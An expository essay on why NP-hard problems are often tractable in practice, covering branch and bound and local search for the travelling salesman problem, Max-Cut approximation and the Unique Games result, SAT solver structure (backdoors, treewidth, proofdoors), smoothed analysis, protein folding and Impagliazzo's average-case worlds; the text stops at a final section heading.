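The standard method is branch and bound. The program stores the best tour it has found so far and divides the remaining tours into groups. For each group, it calculates a lower bound on the length of its tours. If that bound is at least as long as the best tour so far, the program discards the group.

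Six houses stand along a river, three on each bank. Houses on the same bank are 1 km apart, and every trip across the river is 20 km. There are 60 possible tours that visit each house once and return to the start. A tour must cross the river an even number of times. One that crosses twice is 2 × 20 + 4 × 1 = 44 km long, and one that crosses four or more times is at least 4 × 20 + 2 × 1 = 82 km long. A program that already has a 44 km tour can therefore discard the 42 tours with four or more crossings after a single calculation.

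For real maps, programs get their lower bounds from an easier problem called a linear program. Each road gets a number between 0 and 1 that represents how much of it the tour uses. The numbers on the roads at each city must add up to 2, because a tour arrives once and leaves once. The program finds the numbers that give the smallest total length, which it can do in polynomial time. Every real tour meets these conditions, so the shortest tour cannot be shorter than this total.

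The first bound is often weak. In the river example, the shortest solution is two separate triangles, one on each bank, with a total length of only 6 km. The program then adds a cutting plane, an extra condition that every real tour meets but the current solution violates. In this case, the condition is that the numbers on the roads across the river must add up to at least 2. When the program solves the problem again with this condition, the bound rises to 44 km. That equals the length of the tour the program already has, so no tour is shorter.

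On larger maps, the program may run out of useful cutting planes while some roads still have values such as ½. It then picks one of these roads and divides the tours into those that use it and those that don't. It computes a new, usually higher, bound for each group and repeats the process. The worst-case running time is exponential because the program may have to keep dividing groups without discarding any.

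### The largest tours solved exactly

In 1949 the mathematician Julia Robinson described the practical challenge of the traveling salesman problem as finding the best tour when the number of cities is "moderately large, say n = 50". William Cook cites this in *Exact solutions to the traveling salesman problem* to counter the popular belief that NP-hardness makes realistic examples impossible to solve exactly.

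The largest traveling salesman problem that Cook's team at the University of Waterloo has solved to proven optimality is a tour of 119,614 stars. The problem splits into two because 10,215 of the stars have no recorded distance and lie on an artificial outer sphere, so the tour of the other 109,399 is arguably the better record. Solving that smaller tour took ten days on a network of processors, or 127.7 days of combined computing time, according to the University of Waterloo's *hyg109399*. The record in 2006 was a tour of 85,900 points on a computer chip.

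The team also found the shortest walking route to 81,998 bars in South Korea, which takes 178 days to walk, and the shortest through 49,687 British pubs. Fortnow gives the number of possible pub tours as roughly a 3 followed by 211,761 zeros. Finding the pub tour took 250 years of computer time, about 700 times as much as the tour of 109,399 stars, although it has fewer than half as many stops. Better software and faster machines may account for some of the difference, but the number of stops is a poor guide to how hard a particular map is to solve.

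Lower bounds are useful even when a program cannot finish, because they limit how far the best solution found can be from optimal. The University of Waterloo's *3D Star TSPs* lists a tour of 2,079,471 stars that is at most 0.00074% longer than the shortest possible one, and a tour of 1.33 billion stars that is at most 0.4% longer. Such bounds take a lot of calculation, which for a map of about 137 million stars included approximately solving a linear program with 1.8 billion variables.

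### Local search

Most good tours come from local search. The program starts with a complete tour, removes a few roads, reconnects the pieces differently and keeps the result if it is shorter. It repeats this until no small change shortens the tour. It may then start again from a different tour, or combine parts of several good ones.

Zimmer (1993) described an early example in *Discover* magazine. To find a short route through 3,038 points on a circuit board, Cook's team drew 100 routes by repeatedly going to the nearest unvisited point. The team then rearranged each route 100,000 times and kept the shortest result, but did not know whether a shorter route existed.

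Modern versions can find near-optimal tours quickly. According to a University of Waterloo page, Keld Helsgaun had a tour less than 0.1% longer than the best possible one within an hour of receiving the Korean bar data in December 2024. By the next day he had merged 47 tours into one that takes 15,386,177 seconds, which Cook's team later proved to be the shortest possible.

Local search could not have produced that proof, because it examines only the tours it reaches and calculates no bound on the others. A tour that no small change can improve may still be longer than a very different one. For a map of about 1.9 million towns and cities around the world, Helsgaun's record of 7,515,755,956 metres stood from February 2021 until October 2025. Yuichi Nagata then found a tour 44 metres shorter, and nobody knows whether an even shorter one exists.

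Local search for SAT has the same limitation. A program can start with a random assignment and change one variable at a time to reduce the number of violated clauses. Anyone can check a solution it finds, but if it finds none, a solution may still exist.

People planning a day of errands don't need a proof that their route is the shortest. For tasks like this, local search is a more plausible model of thinking than branch and bound. However, a solution then no longer has to be the best answer, and local search provides no estimate of how far from the best it might be.

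### Approximation with a guarantee

Some fast algorithms do come with a guarantee. A well-known one is for Max-Cut, the NP-hard problem of dividing the nodes of a graph into two groups so that as many edges as possible run between them. A host faces this problem when seating guests at two tables to separate as many quarrelling pairs as possible.

Seating each guest by coin toss separates half the pairs on average. In the 1990s Michel Goemans and David Williamson found a polynomial-time method that separates, on average, at least 87.8% as many pairs as the best possible seating.

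Their method first expresses the problem in numbers. Each guest i gets a value xᵢ, which is 1 for one table and −1 for the other. The expression (1 − xᵢxⱼ)/2 is 1 if guests i and j sit apart and 0 if they sit together. Maximising the sum of this expression over all pairs of guests who quarrel is NP-hard.

Goemans and Williamson replaced each number with an arrow of length 1 that can point in any direction in a many-dimensional space. If the arrows for two quarrelling guests are at an angle θ, the pair contributes (1 − cos θ)/2 to the total. Finding the arrows that maximise the total is a semidefinite program, which computers can solve in polynomial time to any desired accuracy. Every real seating corresponds to arrows that all point in one direction or its exact opposite, so the maximum over all arrows is at least the number of pairs that the best seating separates.

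To turn the arrows back into a seating, the algorithm cuts the space in half through the centre at a random angle and seats each guest by the side their arrow falls on. The cut separates two arrows at an angle of θ degrees with probability θ/180. This is at least 0.878 times (1 − cos θ)/2, with the lowest ratio at about 134 degrees. Summed over all quarrels, the average number of quarrelling pairs separated is at least 0.878 times the maximum for the arrows, and so at least 0.878 times the number separated by the best seating.

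Suppose five guests sit in a ring and each quarrels with both neighbours. Splitting them between two tables can separate at most four of the five quarrelling pairs. The best arrows put neighbours 144 degrees apart, for a total of about 4.52. A random cut separates each pair with probability 144/180 = 0.8, so it separates four pairs on average, which is the maximum.

### What the Unique Games theorem settles

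For decades nobody knew whether an algorithm could improve on 0.878. Johan Håstad had shown in the 1990s that guaranteeing more than 16/17, or about 0.941, is NP-hard, but his result left open the range between the two numbers. In 2002 Subhash Khot proposed the Unique Games Conjecture, and he and others later proved that if the conjecture is true, guaranteeing more than 0.878 is also NP-hard. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) explains the conjecture roughly as the claim that satisfying many constraints at once can be extremely hard even if a poor approximation is acceptable.

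The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz gives a more exact statement in a talk abstract posted in Aaronson's *More podcasts, conversations, talks* (2026). She considers a list of equations of the form xᵢ − xⱼ = b, in clock arithmetic with many hours, and states that finding an assignment that satisfies just 1% of them is NP-hard, even if some assignment satisfies 99%.

If an assignment satisfied all the equations, the task would be easy. A program could pick a value for one variable and use the equations to calculate the variables connected to it, then the ones connected to those, and so on. Any starting value would work, because the equations only constrain the differences between variables. When 1% of the equations are wrong, a chain of calculations soon passes through a wrong one, and nothing marks which equations are wrong.

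On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released its AI system's proof of the conjecture, along with a version for the proof checker Lean. Aaronson (2026) explains in *The Mathocalypse* that it follows that, for many optimisation problems, even slightly improving on the approximation from semidefinite programming is NP-hard. The OpenAI paper also contains direct proofs for Max-Cut and a broad family of constraint problems. If P ≠ NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee more than about 0.878 of the best cut on every graph.

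Finding an approximate answer can also be NP-hard, which weakens the argument that minds and machines avoid intractability by settling for good-enough answers. For Max-Cut, a polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee 87% of the best answer, but guaranteeing 88% is NP-hard if the Unique Games Conjecture is true. For the travelling salesman problem, polynomial-time algorithms can get within any fixed percentage of the shortest tour when distances are straight lines on a flat map. When distances can be arbitrary numbers, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee any fixed percentage unless P = NP.

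The theorem is about the worst case, so a simple local search may still find a cut 99% as large as the best one on every graph that comes up in practice.

### Where solvers fail

A solver can also fail on a small problem that people find trivial. For example, eleven pigeons cannot each have their own hole if there are only ten. A SAT formula can represent this problem with one variable for each pairing of a pigeon and a hole, such as "pigeon 3 is in hole 7". The formula has 110 variables and 561 clauses, which require every pigeon to have a hole and forbid any two from sharing one.

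The trouble comes from how solvers derive new clauses. In the guest example, conditions 2 and 3 together imply that Dee and Eve cannot both come, because Dee would bring Fay. Logicians call this step resolution, and solvers derive every learned clause by a chain of such steps. So when a solver shows that a formula has no solution, it has in effect produced a resolution proof. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the shortest resolution proof for pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with the number of holes. A solver therefore needs exponential time on these formulas, however well it orders its choices or schedules its restarts.

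People see the answer at once because they count. Clauses about individual pigeons and holes don't express counting well, and a solver can't directly apply a conflict involving pigeons 1 and 2 to pigeons 3 and 4, although the situation is exactly the same. According to slides from CRIL, a computer science laboratory in France, a proof system based on cutting planes solves these formulas in polynomial time. Adding up the limit of one pigeon per hole gives at most 10 pigeons, while adding up the requirement of at least one hole per pigeon gives at least 11, so the contradiction follows in one line.

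A program can also detect that the pigeons are interchangeable and add clauses that rule out assignments that merely rearrange them. The winner of the 2026 main track combined the solver Kissat with Satsuma, a tool that exploits symmetries in this way. Pigeonhole formulas are hard for one method of reasoning, although the underlying problem is easy.

Formulas that encode ciphers are a more serious obstacle. An attacker who has a message and its encrypted version can write a SAT formula whose variables include the bits of the secret key, so that any satisfying assignment gives a key that encrypts the message to that version. But cipher designers try to make every output bit depend on every key bit in a complicated way. A solver must then guess most of the key before propagation forces any useful values, and each clause it learns tends to rule out only a few keys.

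Unless the cipher has a mathematical weakness, this is hardly better than trying the keys one by one. Trying every 128-bit key would take about 11 trillion years at a billion billion keys a second. Fortnow observed in 2022 that the great advances in solving NP-hard problems had mostly not threatened cryptography, apart from attacks similar to exhaustive search on short keys. Unlike everyday problems such as planning errands around a town, ciphers are designed to be hard to break even for typical keys.

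## Why are the cases met in practice often easy?

A SAT solver can fail on a formula from cryptography but quickly solve a larger one from chip design. NP-hardness applies to the problem as a whole, so it cannot explain the difference. Researchers have looked for a measurable property that the easy formulas share. If they found one, psychologists could ask whether everyday problems have it too.

Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, set two requirements for a property that would explain why practical formulas are often easy. It should predict how long solvers take on real formulas, and it should support a proof that formulas with the property are easy. They concluded that no property known at the time met both requirements for a large share of industrial formulas, which engineers use to test and verify hardware and software.

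### Backdoors

In the guest-list example, the host only has to decide about Bob and Dee. Inviting both forces the host to invite Fay and leave out Eve, Ann and Cal, which satisfies every condition. *Backdoors To Typical Case Complexity* (Williams, Gomes and Selman, 2003) calls such a set of variables a backdoor, meaning that some setting of them lets a fast procedure, such as propagation, find a solution. In a strong backdoor, every setting lets the procedure either find a solution or reach a contradiction. Bob, Dee and Eve form a strong backdoor, so a host who knew this could settle the problem with eight trials instead of 256.

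Some practical formulas have very small backdoors, which are sets of variables that, once given the right values, let a solver find a solution by simplification alone. The smallest backdoor that Williams and colleagues recorded for a logistics-planning formula with 6,783 variables contained 12. For the other four formulas they tested, which had 1,235 to 8,704 variables, the smallest recorded backdoors contained between 14 and 53.

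Twelve variables have only 4,096 settings, but the solver also has to find the right twelve. There are about 2 × 10³⁷ ways to choose 12 variables from 6,783, and finding a small backdoor is itself a hard problem in general. Williams and colleagues proved that search takes polynomial time if the backdoor has roughly log n variables and a good heuristic steers the solver towards them. Without the heuristic, the bounds they proved are larger than polynomial. Even knowing the right variables may not be enough, because *Existence versus Exploitation* (2017) describes formulas whose backdoors are easy to find but hard to assign values to.

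Backdoor size is also a poor guide to solving time. Zulkoski, Martins and colleagues (2017) studied about 7,000 formulas in *Relating Complexity-theoretic Parameters with SAT Solver Performance*. The backdoors they found averaged 3% of the variables in industrial formulas and 11% in random ones, but their size explained almost none of the variation in solving time among industrial formulas.

### Treewidth and communities

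Other explanations are based on how a formula's variables connect. These connections form a graph with a node for each variable and an edge between any two that share a clause.

Suppose the graph forms a chain of 1,000 blocks of ten variables, and each block shares three variables with the next. A program can work through the chain one block at a time. At each boundary it records which of the eight settings of the shared variables are compatible with everything so far, then forgets the earlier blocks. This takes about 1,000 × 2¹⁰ checks, or a million, although the formula has 7,003 variables. Treewidth measures roughly how large the blocks must be when the graph is arranged as a chain or a branching tree. Given such an arrangement, SAT can be solved in time exponential in the treewidth but linear in the length of the formula, so it is fixed-parameter tractable.

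The proof is correct, but it does not explain how solvers perform in practice. Li and colleagues point out that many industrial formulas have large treewidth and are still easy to solve.

In a formula's graph, a community is a group of variables with many edges to each other and few to the rest. A score called modularity measures how cleanly the graph divides into communities. Industrial formulas tend to score high and random ones low. But a high score doesn't guarantee that a formula is easy, because one can hide a small, hard random formula inside a community or in the links between communities.

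Li and colleagues tried to fix this by repeatedly dividing communities into smaller ones. They expected to find this nested structure in industrial formulas because people tend to design systems as parts within parts. A statistical model using 49 measures of this structure, together with some older measures, accounted for 83% of the variation in the logarithm of solving time, but only 48% for cryptographic formulas alone. There is still no proof that such structure makes formulas easy, since Li and colleagues could also construct formulas that score well on combinations of their measures and still require resolution proofs of superpolynomial length.

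How well such models work depends heavily on which formulas they are fitted to. The table gives the share of variation in log solving time that Zulkoski and colleagues could explain for two collections of formulas.

| What the model uses | Industrial formulas from many sources | Formulas from one software-testing tool |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers of variables and clauses | 3% | 84% |
| The same, plus backdoors | 4% | 54% |
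| The same, plus communities | 6% | 86% |
| The same, plus treewidth | 5% | 91% |
| Best mix of five measures | 29% | 93% |

Each figure covers only the formulas for which the team could compute the measures, so small differences between rows mean little. The difference between columns is much larger. Size alone predicts solving time well for formulas from a single tool, and structural measures add little to the prediction. When the formulas come from many sources, even the best combination of measures leaves most of the variation in solving time unexplained.

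### A test on growing circuits

Measuring how solving time grows with formula size requires comparing related formulas, so Zhang, Xia and colleagues built families of them from 766 hardware-checking problems (*Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, 2026). Each formula tests whether a system can first go wrong at step K, and contains one copy of the system's rules for each step. They timed a clause-learning solver on these formulas, raising K as far as 100.

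Solving time grew linearly in 333 families, faster than linearly but still polynomially in 268, and exponentially in 148. The other 17 had no clear pattern. These labels come from curves fitted over a limited range, so they don't prove how solving time grows for larger K. But almost a fifth of these industrial families looked exponential, so it is too broad to say that industrial formulas are easy. With an older type of solver that does not learn clauses, solving time grew linearly in only 169 families.

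The older explanations could not separate the easy families from the hard ones. Modularity, for example, was high both in families where solving time grew linearly and in those where it grew exponentially. Each new step connects only to its neighbours, so a program that worked block by block would take linear time on all 766 families, including the hard ones.

Zhang and colleagues also shuffled the clauses, and the variables within each clause, in formulas from the linear families. Average solving time rose by 738%. Shuffling leaves the graph and the size of the smallest backdoor unchanged, so neither can explain the slowdown. Solving probably slowed because the solver chooses variables partly by how the formula is written, and the original order happened to suit it.

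### Summaries between parts

Zhang and colleagues favour an explanation that involves the order in which a solver works. Suppose the first ten steps of a circuit guarantee that a counter never exceeds 5, and nothing else about those steps matters later. A solver that has derived this fact never needs to return to them. Logicians call such a summary an interpolant. It follows from the part of the formula already covered, contains only variables which that part shares with the rest, and contradicts the rest.

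A chain of these summaries, one for each boundary between parts, is a proofdoor. Singh, Vinyals and Ganesh (2026), in *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers*, proved that a formula with no solution has a resolution proof of length at most proportional to

n × 3^(w + s) × k × c

where n is the number of variables, k is the number of parts, c is the largest number of clauses in a summary, w measures how tangled each part is, and s is the number of clauses from one summary that any clause in the next depends on. If w and s grow no faster than log n, and k and c no faster than n, the whole expression is polynomial. An idealised solver that makes the right choices can then find such a proof in polynomial time.

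The evidence so far is encouraging but incomplete. Zhang and colleagues used one method of computing summaries to check whether a real solver derived the summaries' content in order. Among the families where the check finished, the solver did so in 102 of 133 linear ones and 7 of 18 exponential ones. But the check ran out of time on almost half of the linear families and three-quarters of the exponential ones. The theorem also doesn't cover formulas that have solutions.

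A small proofdoor almost describes an easy proof, so we still need to explain why engineers' formulas would have small proofdoors. Cristopher Moore, who studies computational complexity at the Santa Fe Institute, offers a plausible explanation in *BI 240 Cristopher Moore* (2026), an interview on the podcast Brain Inspired. A chip is "designed by people who want it to work", and they build it from modules that each do a fairly simple job. A solver can prove that each module works and combine the results.

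### Random formulas and the phase transition

Researchers also study formulas that are generated at random rather than designed. To make a random 3-SAT formula, a program repeatedly picks three variables, negates each with probability one half, and joins them into a clause. Almost all large formulas with fewer than about 4.27 clauses per variable have a solution, and almost all with more have none. Physicists call such a sudden change a phase transition, as when water freezes. Typical solvers take longest on formulas close to this ratio.

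Solutions disappear as clauses are added because each clause rules out one-eighth of all assignments. A formula with n variables and m clauses therefore has on average 2ⁿ × (7/8)ᵐ solutions. For 100 variables, this is about 5 trillion at 3 clauses per variable, about 220,000 at 4.27 and 0.00002 at 6. The average falls to one at about 5.19 clauses per variable, but the true threshold is lower because a few formulas with huge numbers of solutions pull the average up.

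Well below the threshold, there are so many solutions that a solver can make many arbitrary choices and still find one. Well above it, the variables are so constrained that a few choices force a contradiction, and the solver can abandon each branch early. Close to the threshold, a bad choice may cause no conflict until the solver has set many more variables.

According to Moore, the solutions start as one large cloud, in which small changes lead from one solution to another, and break into separate clusters as constraints accumulate. Moving between clusters is like unpacking a nearly full car and reloading it differently.

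Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that, at any fixed ratio above the threshold, resolution proofs for random formulas almost always grow exponentially with the number of variables. Formulas with higher ratios are easier only in that the growth rate is lower.

The threshold of 4.27 clauses per variable assumes that clauses are random, and industrial clauses are not, so distance from the threshold may not explain why practical problems are easy. Zhang and colleagues found similar ratios of clauses to variables in their linear and exponential families, and Li and colleagues note that easy and hard formulas can have the same ratio. Li and colleagues also found that the number of links between the largest communities grows in proportion to the number of variables in random formulas, but more slowly in verification formulas. Random formulas therefore have fewer natural places to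 divide the work.

### Smoothed analysis

Hard cases may be rare because they depend on exact coincidences that small disturbances would destroy. The best-known evidence comes from the simplex method, a popular algorithm for linear programs like those that give lower bounds on tours. The conditions in a linear program enclose a many-sided solid, and if an optimum exists, at least one corner of the solid is optimal. The simplex method moves from corner to corner, improving the solution until no further improvement is possible.

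In practice, the number of steps the simplex method takes is roughly proportional to the dimensions of the problem. But in 1972 Victor Klee and George Minty built a slightly distorted cube on which a standard version of the method visits every corner. A cube in d dimensions has 2ᵈ corners, which is about 10¹⁵ for d = 50.

Spielman and Teng (2001), in *Smoothed Analysis of Algorithms*, introduced a measure between the worst case and the average case. An adversary picks any input x, and then random noise of typical size σ changes every number in it slightly. The smoothed complexity is the highest average running time that the adversary can achieve:

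maximum over x of the average over g of T(x + σg)

Here g is standard random noise and T is the running time. The measure gives the worst case when there is no noise, and an average case when the noise is so large that the original input hardly matters. Spielman and Teng proved that a version of the simplex method has polynomial smoothed complexity. In an overview, they compare smoothed complexity to the highest peak on a graph of running times after the graph has been blurred. Blurring removes narrow spikes but leaves broad plateaus.

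The spikes are narrow because of the geometry. The version they analysed follows the outline of the solid's two-dimensional shadow. A very long path needs a shadow with a huge number of corners, so many of the shadow's sides must meet at almost straight angles. Random noise is unlikely to leave so many nearly flat corners intact.

The first bound was far too large to explain the simplex method's speed. It grew as n⁸⁶ × d⁵⁵ × σ⁻³⁰ for n conditions, d variables and noise of size σ, and n⁸⁶ alone is 10¹⁷² when n is 100. In *Optimal Smoothed Analysis of the Simplex Method*, Bach and Huiberts (2025) reduced the main term to d^2.75 × (log n)^1.75 / √σ, which grows only tenfold when the noise is 100 times smaller. They also showed that no simplex method can make this dependence on the noise much weaker.

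It is less certain that the theory describes real linear programs. In *Beyond Smoothed Analysis*, Bach, Black and colleagues (2025) note that fewer than 0.1% of the entries in most practical programs are non-zero, while the theory's noise makes every entry non-zero. If noise affects only the non-zero entries, a common version of the simplex method still takes exponential time on Klee–Minty cubes. Real data can also contain exact relationships that random noise would destroy. In one practical program, independently changing the numbers in a single condition by 0.1% made the original solution miss that condition's limit by 150% on average. Bach and colleagues instead prove a polynomial bound from assumptions based on how working software scales its inputs and tolerates small errors.

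This result also doesn't explain why NP-hard problems are often easy in practice. Other algorithms solve linear programs in polynomial time even in the worst case, so smoothed analysis explains only why one method is fast. Researchers have also applied it to local search for the travelling salesman problem, where it shows that the search soon reaches a tour it can't improve, but not that this tour is the shortest. Smoothed analysis suits SAT less well, because a clause can't be changed by 0.1% as a number can.

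### Protein folding

Protein folding seems to solve an NP-hard problem. A protein is a chain of amino acids, and Christian Anfinsen's experiments in the 1960s showed that some unfolded proteins regain their working shape without help. The usual explanation is that this shape has the lowest free energy available to the chain, so folding looks like a search for a minimum.

A simplified model of protein folding divides amino acids into those that avoid water and those that don't, and lays the chain on a grid so that it never crosses itself. The best fold has the most pairs of water-avoiding amino acids that are next to each other on the grid but not in the chain. In 1998 Bonnie Berger and Tom Leighton proved that finding this fold on a three-dimensional grid is NP-hard, and Pierluigi Crescenzi and colleagues proved the same for a two-dimensional grid.

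Many proteins fold in under a second, which they could not do by trying every possible shape. If each of the 100 amino acids in a chain could take three positions, the chain would have about 5 × 10⁴⁷ shapes, and testing ten trillion a second would take more than 10²⁷ years. *Complexity no bar to AI* quotes the futurist Ramez Naam, who cited some cases of protein folding as exponentially difficult in an argument against runaway AI progress.

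However, physical systems do not reliably find their lowest-energy state. Moore gives the example of window glass, whose lowest-energy state is a crystal. Molten glass gets stuck in a jumbled arrangement as it cools, because its atoms would have to pass through higher-energy arrangements to reach a lower-energy one. A protein whose sequence created similar obstacles would presumably get stuck too. The natural explanation for why proteins in cells do fold is that evolution kept sequences that fold and discarded most of the others, since a chain that tangles is usually useless to its cell.

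If so, random sequences should fold much less well than natural ones. Anthony Keefe and Jack Szostak tested this indirectly in 2001 by searching trillions of random chains of 80 amino acids for any that bound ATP, a molecule that cells use to carry energy. They estimated that about one in 100 billion bound it. This is a lower limit on the share that fold, because a chain can fold without binding ATP, but it suggests that useful folded proteins are a tiny minority.

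Natural proteins also show signs of selection for easy folding. Joseph Bryngelson and Peter Wolynes proposed in 1987 that these proteins' sequences have little "frustration", meaning that contacts which help one part of the chain seldom harm another. Small moves towards lower energy then usually lead towards the final shape. The bacterial enzyme alpha-lytic protease is an exception. It would take more than a thousand years to fold alone, so the cell makes it with an extra segment that guides the folding and then comes off. Its working shape isn't the most stable one, which is possible because natural selection favours proteins that work, whether or not they reach the energy minimum.

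Foldable protein sequences can come from design as well as from evolution. In 2003 Brian Kuhlman and colleagues designed a 93-amino-acid protein with a shape unknown in nature, and it folded as planned. The important factor is selection for folding, whether by evolution or by a designer.

The neural network AlphaFold 2 also benefits from this selection. In 2020 it predicted many protein structures almost as accurately as laboratory methods measure them. It was trained on known structures, and it compares each new sequence with its evolutionary relatives. The comparison helps because amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to evolve together, and accuracy falls when a protein has few known relatives. AlphaFold 2 does not find minimum-energy folds for arbitrary chains, so its success doesn't conflict with the hardness proofs.

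The evolutionary explanation therefore fits the evidence well, but the sequences in the hardness proofs are constructed artificially to encode other problems. Most random chains probably fail for simpler reasons, such as clumping together or having no single preferred shape, so natural selection may rarely have had to eliminate sequences like those in the proofs.

### What a creature's environment would need

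Moore thinks that brains and their surroundings have adapted to each other in a similar way, as have languages and their speakers. But saying that the world has structure is too vague to explain why thinking is fast, since Zhang and colleagues found linear and exponential families that came from the same tool and had no obvious difference in form.

Backdoors help only if a few facts settle most of the others and the creature attends to those facts early. For someone planning errands, the pharmacy's closing time may fix nearly the whole route. A person who considered the errands in alphabetical order would gain much less from this, just as shuffled formulas slow a solver down.

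Summaries help only if the environment consists of parts that affect each other through a few quantities. A cook can forget how a sauce was made once it is ready, because only its taste, temperature and amount affect the rest of the meal. The creature must also meet or examine the parts in an order that keeps the summaries short.

Smoothed analysis would apply if hard cases depended on exact coincidences that ordinary variation disrupts. This is plausible for reaching and walking, where a slightly different position usually calls for a slightly different movement. It is less plausible for tasks with sharp rules, such as scheduling, where moving one appointment by a minute can make the whole plan impossible.

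The explanation from protein folding requires some process that removes the hard cases. People often remove them by abandoning projects that prove too complicated, writing rules that others can follow, and arranging their homes so they can find things. A creature that cannot choose or reshape its problems depends more on luck to meet easy ones.

Any of these conditions can fail when an opponent chooses the problem, as a cipher designer does. Moore places puzzles between ciphers and natural scenes, because puzzle makers want them to be solvable but not too easy. Opponents also exist in nature, where evolution can favour difficult cases. For example, a moth whose wings match tree bark survives by making a bird's visual search harder.

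## Are hard problems easy on average?

Average-case complexity is the difficulty of a problem on instances drawn from a stated probability distribution. The distribution matters because cipher designers can produce millions of hard instances, while chip designers often produce easy ones without trying. If every NP problem were easy on average, however people or nature generated its instances, a brain would rarely get stuck. Psychologists would then have little need to look for special structure in the brain's surroundings to explain how it copes.

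### Defining "easy on average"

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in 1986. It deals with distributional problems, each of which is a problem paired with a probability distribution over its instances (Bogdanov and Trevisan, *Average-Case Complexity*, 2008).

Defining a problem as easy on average when some algorithm solves it in polynomial expected time gives inconsistent results, because the expected time can be polynomial on one machine and exponential on another. Suppose an algorithm takes n² steps on every input of n bits except one, on which it takes 2ⁿ. There are 2ⁿ inputs, so the slow one adds only about one step to the average, which is about 2,501 steps for n = 50. Now suppose a second machine needs t² steps to do what the first does in t. The slow input then takes 2²ⁿ steps and adds 2ⁿ to the average, which rises to about 10¹⁵ for n = 50, even though the algorithm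 is still slow on only that input.

The median running time avoids this problem but is too weak a test of efficiency, because an algorithm that takes polynomial time on 70% of inputs and exponential time on the rest would pass.

Levin's definition allows very long runs as long as they are correspondingly rare. An algorithm runs in polynomial time on average if there is a polynomial p and a number ε above zero such that, for every T,

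probability of taking at least T steps ≤ p(n) / T^ε

Both versions of the algorithm above pass this test with p(n) = n² and ε = ½. On the slower machine, for example, the bad input takes 2²ⁿ steps, so its probability must be at most n²/2ⁿ. Its actual probability is 1/2ⁿ, which is within that limit.

Impagliazzo (1995), in *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity*, explains the definition as a contest between a problem setter and a solver. If the setter samples at random, finding an instance that takes the solver T steps requires roughly T^ε attempts. The solver therefore needs at most polynomially more time than the setter.

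### One problem under two distributions

Three-colouring is the NP-complete problem of colouring the nodes of a graph with three colours so that no edge joins two nodes of the same colour. Suppose a coin toss decides whether each pair of nodes has an edge. A graph with 100 nodes contains about 3.9 million groups of four nodes, and each group has a 1 in 64 chance of having all six possible edges, so about 61,000 groups have all six on average. A single such group makes three-colouring impossible. A program can look for such a group and search exhaustively only if it finds none. It runs in polynomial time on average because graphs that need the exhaustive search are extremely rare.

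However, a problem is easy on average under the "universal" distribution only if it is also easy in the worst case. This distribution gives each instance a probability of about 2^(−K), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that prints the instance. Bogdanov and Trevisan present Li and Vitányi's proof of this result.

Suppose a fast algorithm gives wrong answers on instances of size n whose total probability is at most 1/n³. A short program can find the first of these instances by going through all instances of size n in order and checking the algorithm's answers by exhaustive search. The program needs little more than the number n, which takes about log n bits, so the instance it prints has a probability of roughly 1/n. For large enough n, this exceeds the 1/n³ limit, so the algorithm can't make any mistakes. A lookup table can correct its mistakes on smaller instances.

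Three-colouring is therefore easy on average for coin-toss graphs and, if P ≠ NP, hard on average under the universal distribution. But nobody could generate instances from the universal distribution, which *Fifty Years of P vs. NP and the Possibility of the Impossible* describes as uncomputable even if P = NP. Theorists usually study only samplable distributions, whose instances a polynomial-time program can generate from random bits. Bogdanov and Trevisan think one can argue that every distribution found in nature is samplable.

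### A complete problem for the average case

An ordinary NP-completeness proof may translate common instances of one problem into very rare instances of another. An algorithm that fails only on those rare instances would then fail on nearly all the common instances of the first problem. Levin therefore added the requirement that the translation, called a reduction, produce each instance of the second problem at most polynomially more often than that problem's own distribution does.

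Levin proved that a problem called bounded halting is complete in this sense. An instance consists of a nondeterministic program, an input and a time limit, all chosen more or less uniformly at random, and the question is whether some run of the program accepts the input within the limit. The translation compresses an instance of the original problem that has probability 1/2ᵏ into a code about k bits long, which a random string also matches with probability about 1/2ᵏ. The program in the translated instance decompresses the code and then checks possible solutions to the original problem.

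Impagliazzo and Levin extended the result in 1990. If bounded halting is easy on average, so is every NP problem under every samplable distribution.

But bounded halting is an artificial problem. Bogdanov and Trevisan noted that the theory had produced few results about natural problems with natural distributions. For instance, researchers believe that random 3-SAT is hard for some ratios of clauses to variables, but completeness results of this kind don't establish that.

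### Impagliazzo's five worlds

Impagliazzo described five possible worlds, and nobody had ruled out any of them. Three of them differ in whether one-way functions exist and what people can build from them. A one-way function f is easy to compute but hard to reverse. Given f(x) for a random x, no polynomial-time algorithm has more than a negligible chance of finding an input that produces the same output. Multiplying two large primes is a candidate, because nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from their product.

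| World | What is true there | What a problem-solver can do | What a code-maker can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or nearly so | Solve any problem whose answers are easy to check | Nothing secure |
| Heuristica | NP problems are hard in the worst case but easy on average for every samplable distribution | Solve almost every problem that comes up | Nothing secure |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on average, but there are no one-way functions | Often get stuck | Nothing secure |
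| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key cryptography does not | Often get stuck | Sign messages, and encrypt them for people who already share a key |
| Cryptomania | Public-key cryptography exists | Often get stuck | Also agree on a key with a stranger over an open line |

Impagliazzo illustrates the worlds with a teacher, Professor Grouse, who wants to humiliate the young Gauss by giving him a problem he can't solve and then showing the class the answer. In Algorithmica, Grouse has no way to do this. In Heuristica, Grouse might need a week to find a problem that takes Gauss more than a day.

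Heuristica may still be much less comfortable than Algorithmica, because the time needed to solve a problem can depend on how long someone took to think it up. Suppose solving a problem takes twice as long as thinking it up, and each solution leads to the next problem. The total time then triples with each problem. After ten problems, it is 59,049 times the time spent thinking up the first one. Long projects could therefore become infeasible even though each step was "easy on average".

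In Pessiland, Grouse can easily generate problems that Gauss can't solve, but Grouse can't solve them either. Impagliazzo considers this the worst of the five worlds, although it would have some surprisingly good learning algorithms, such as one that learns to predict an unknown program by watching its inputs and outputs.

In Minicrypt, Grouse finally wins by choosing x, computing f(x) and asking the class for an input that gives this result. In Cryptomania, Grouse and a favourite pupil can talk in front of Gauss and still agree on a problem that only the two of them can solve.

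### Why secure codes rule out Heuristica

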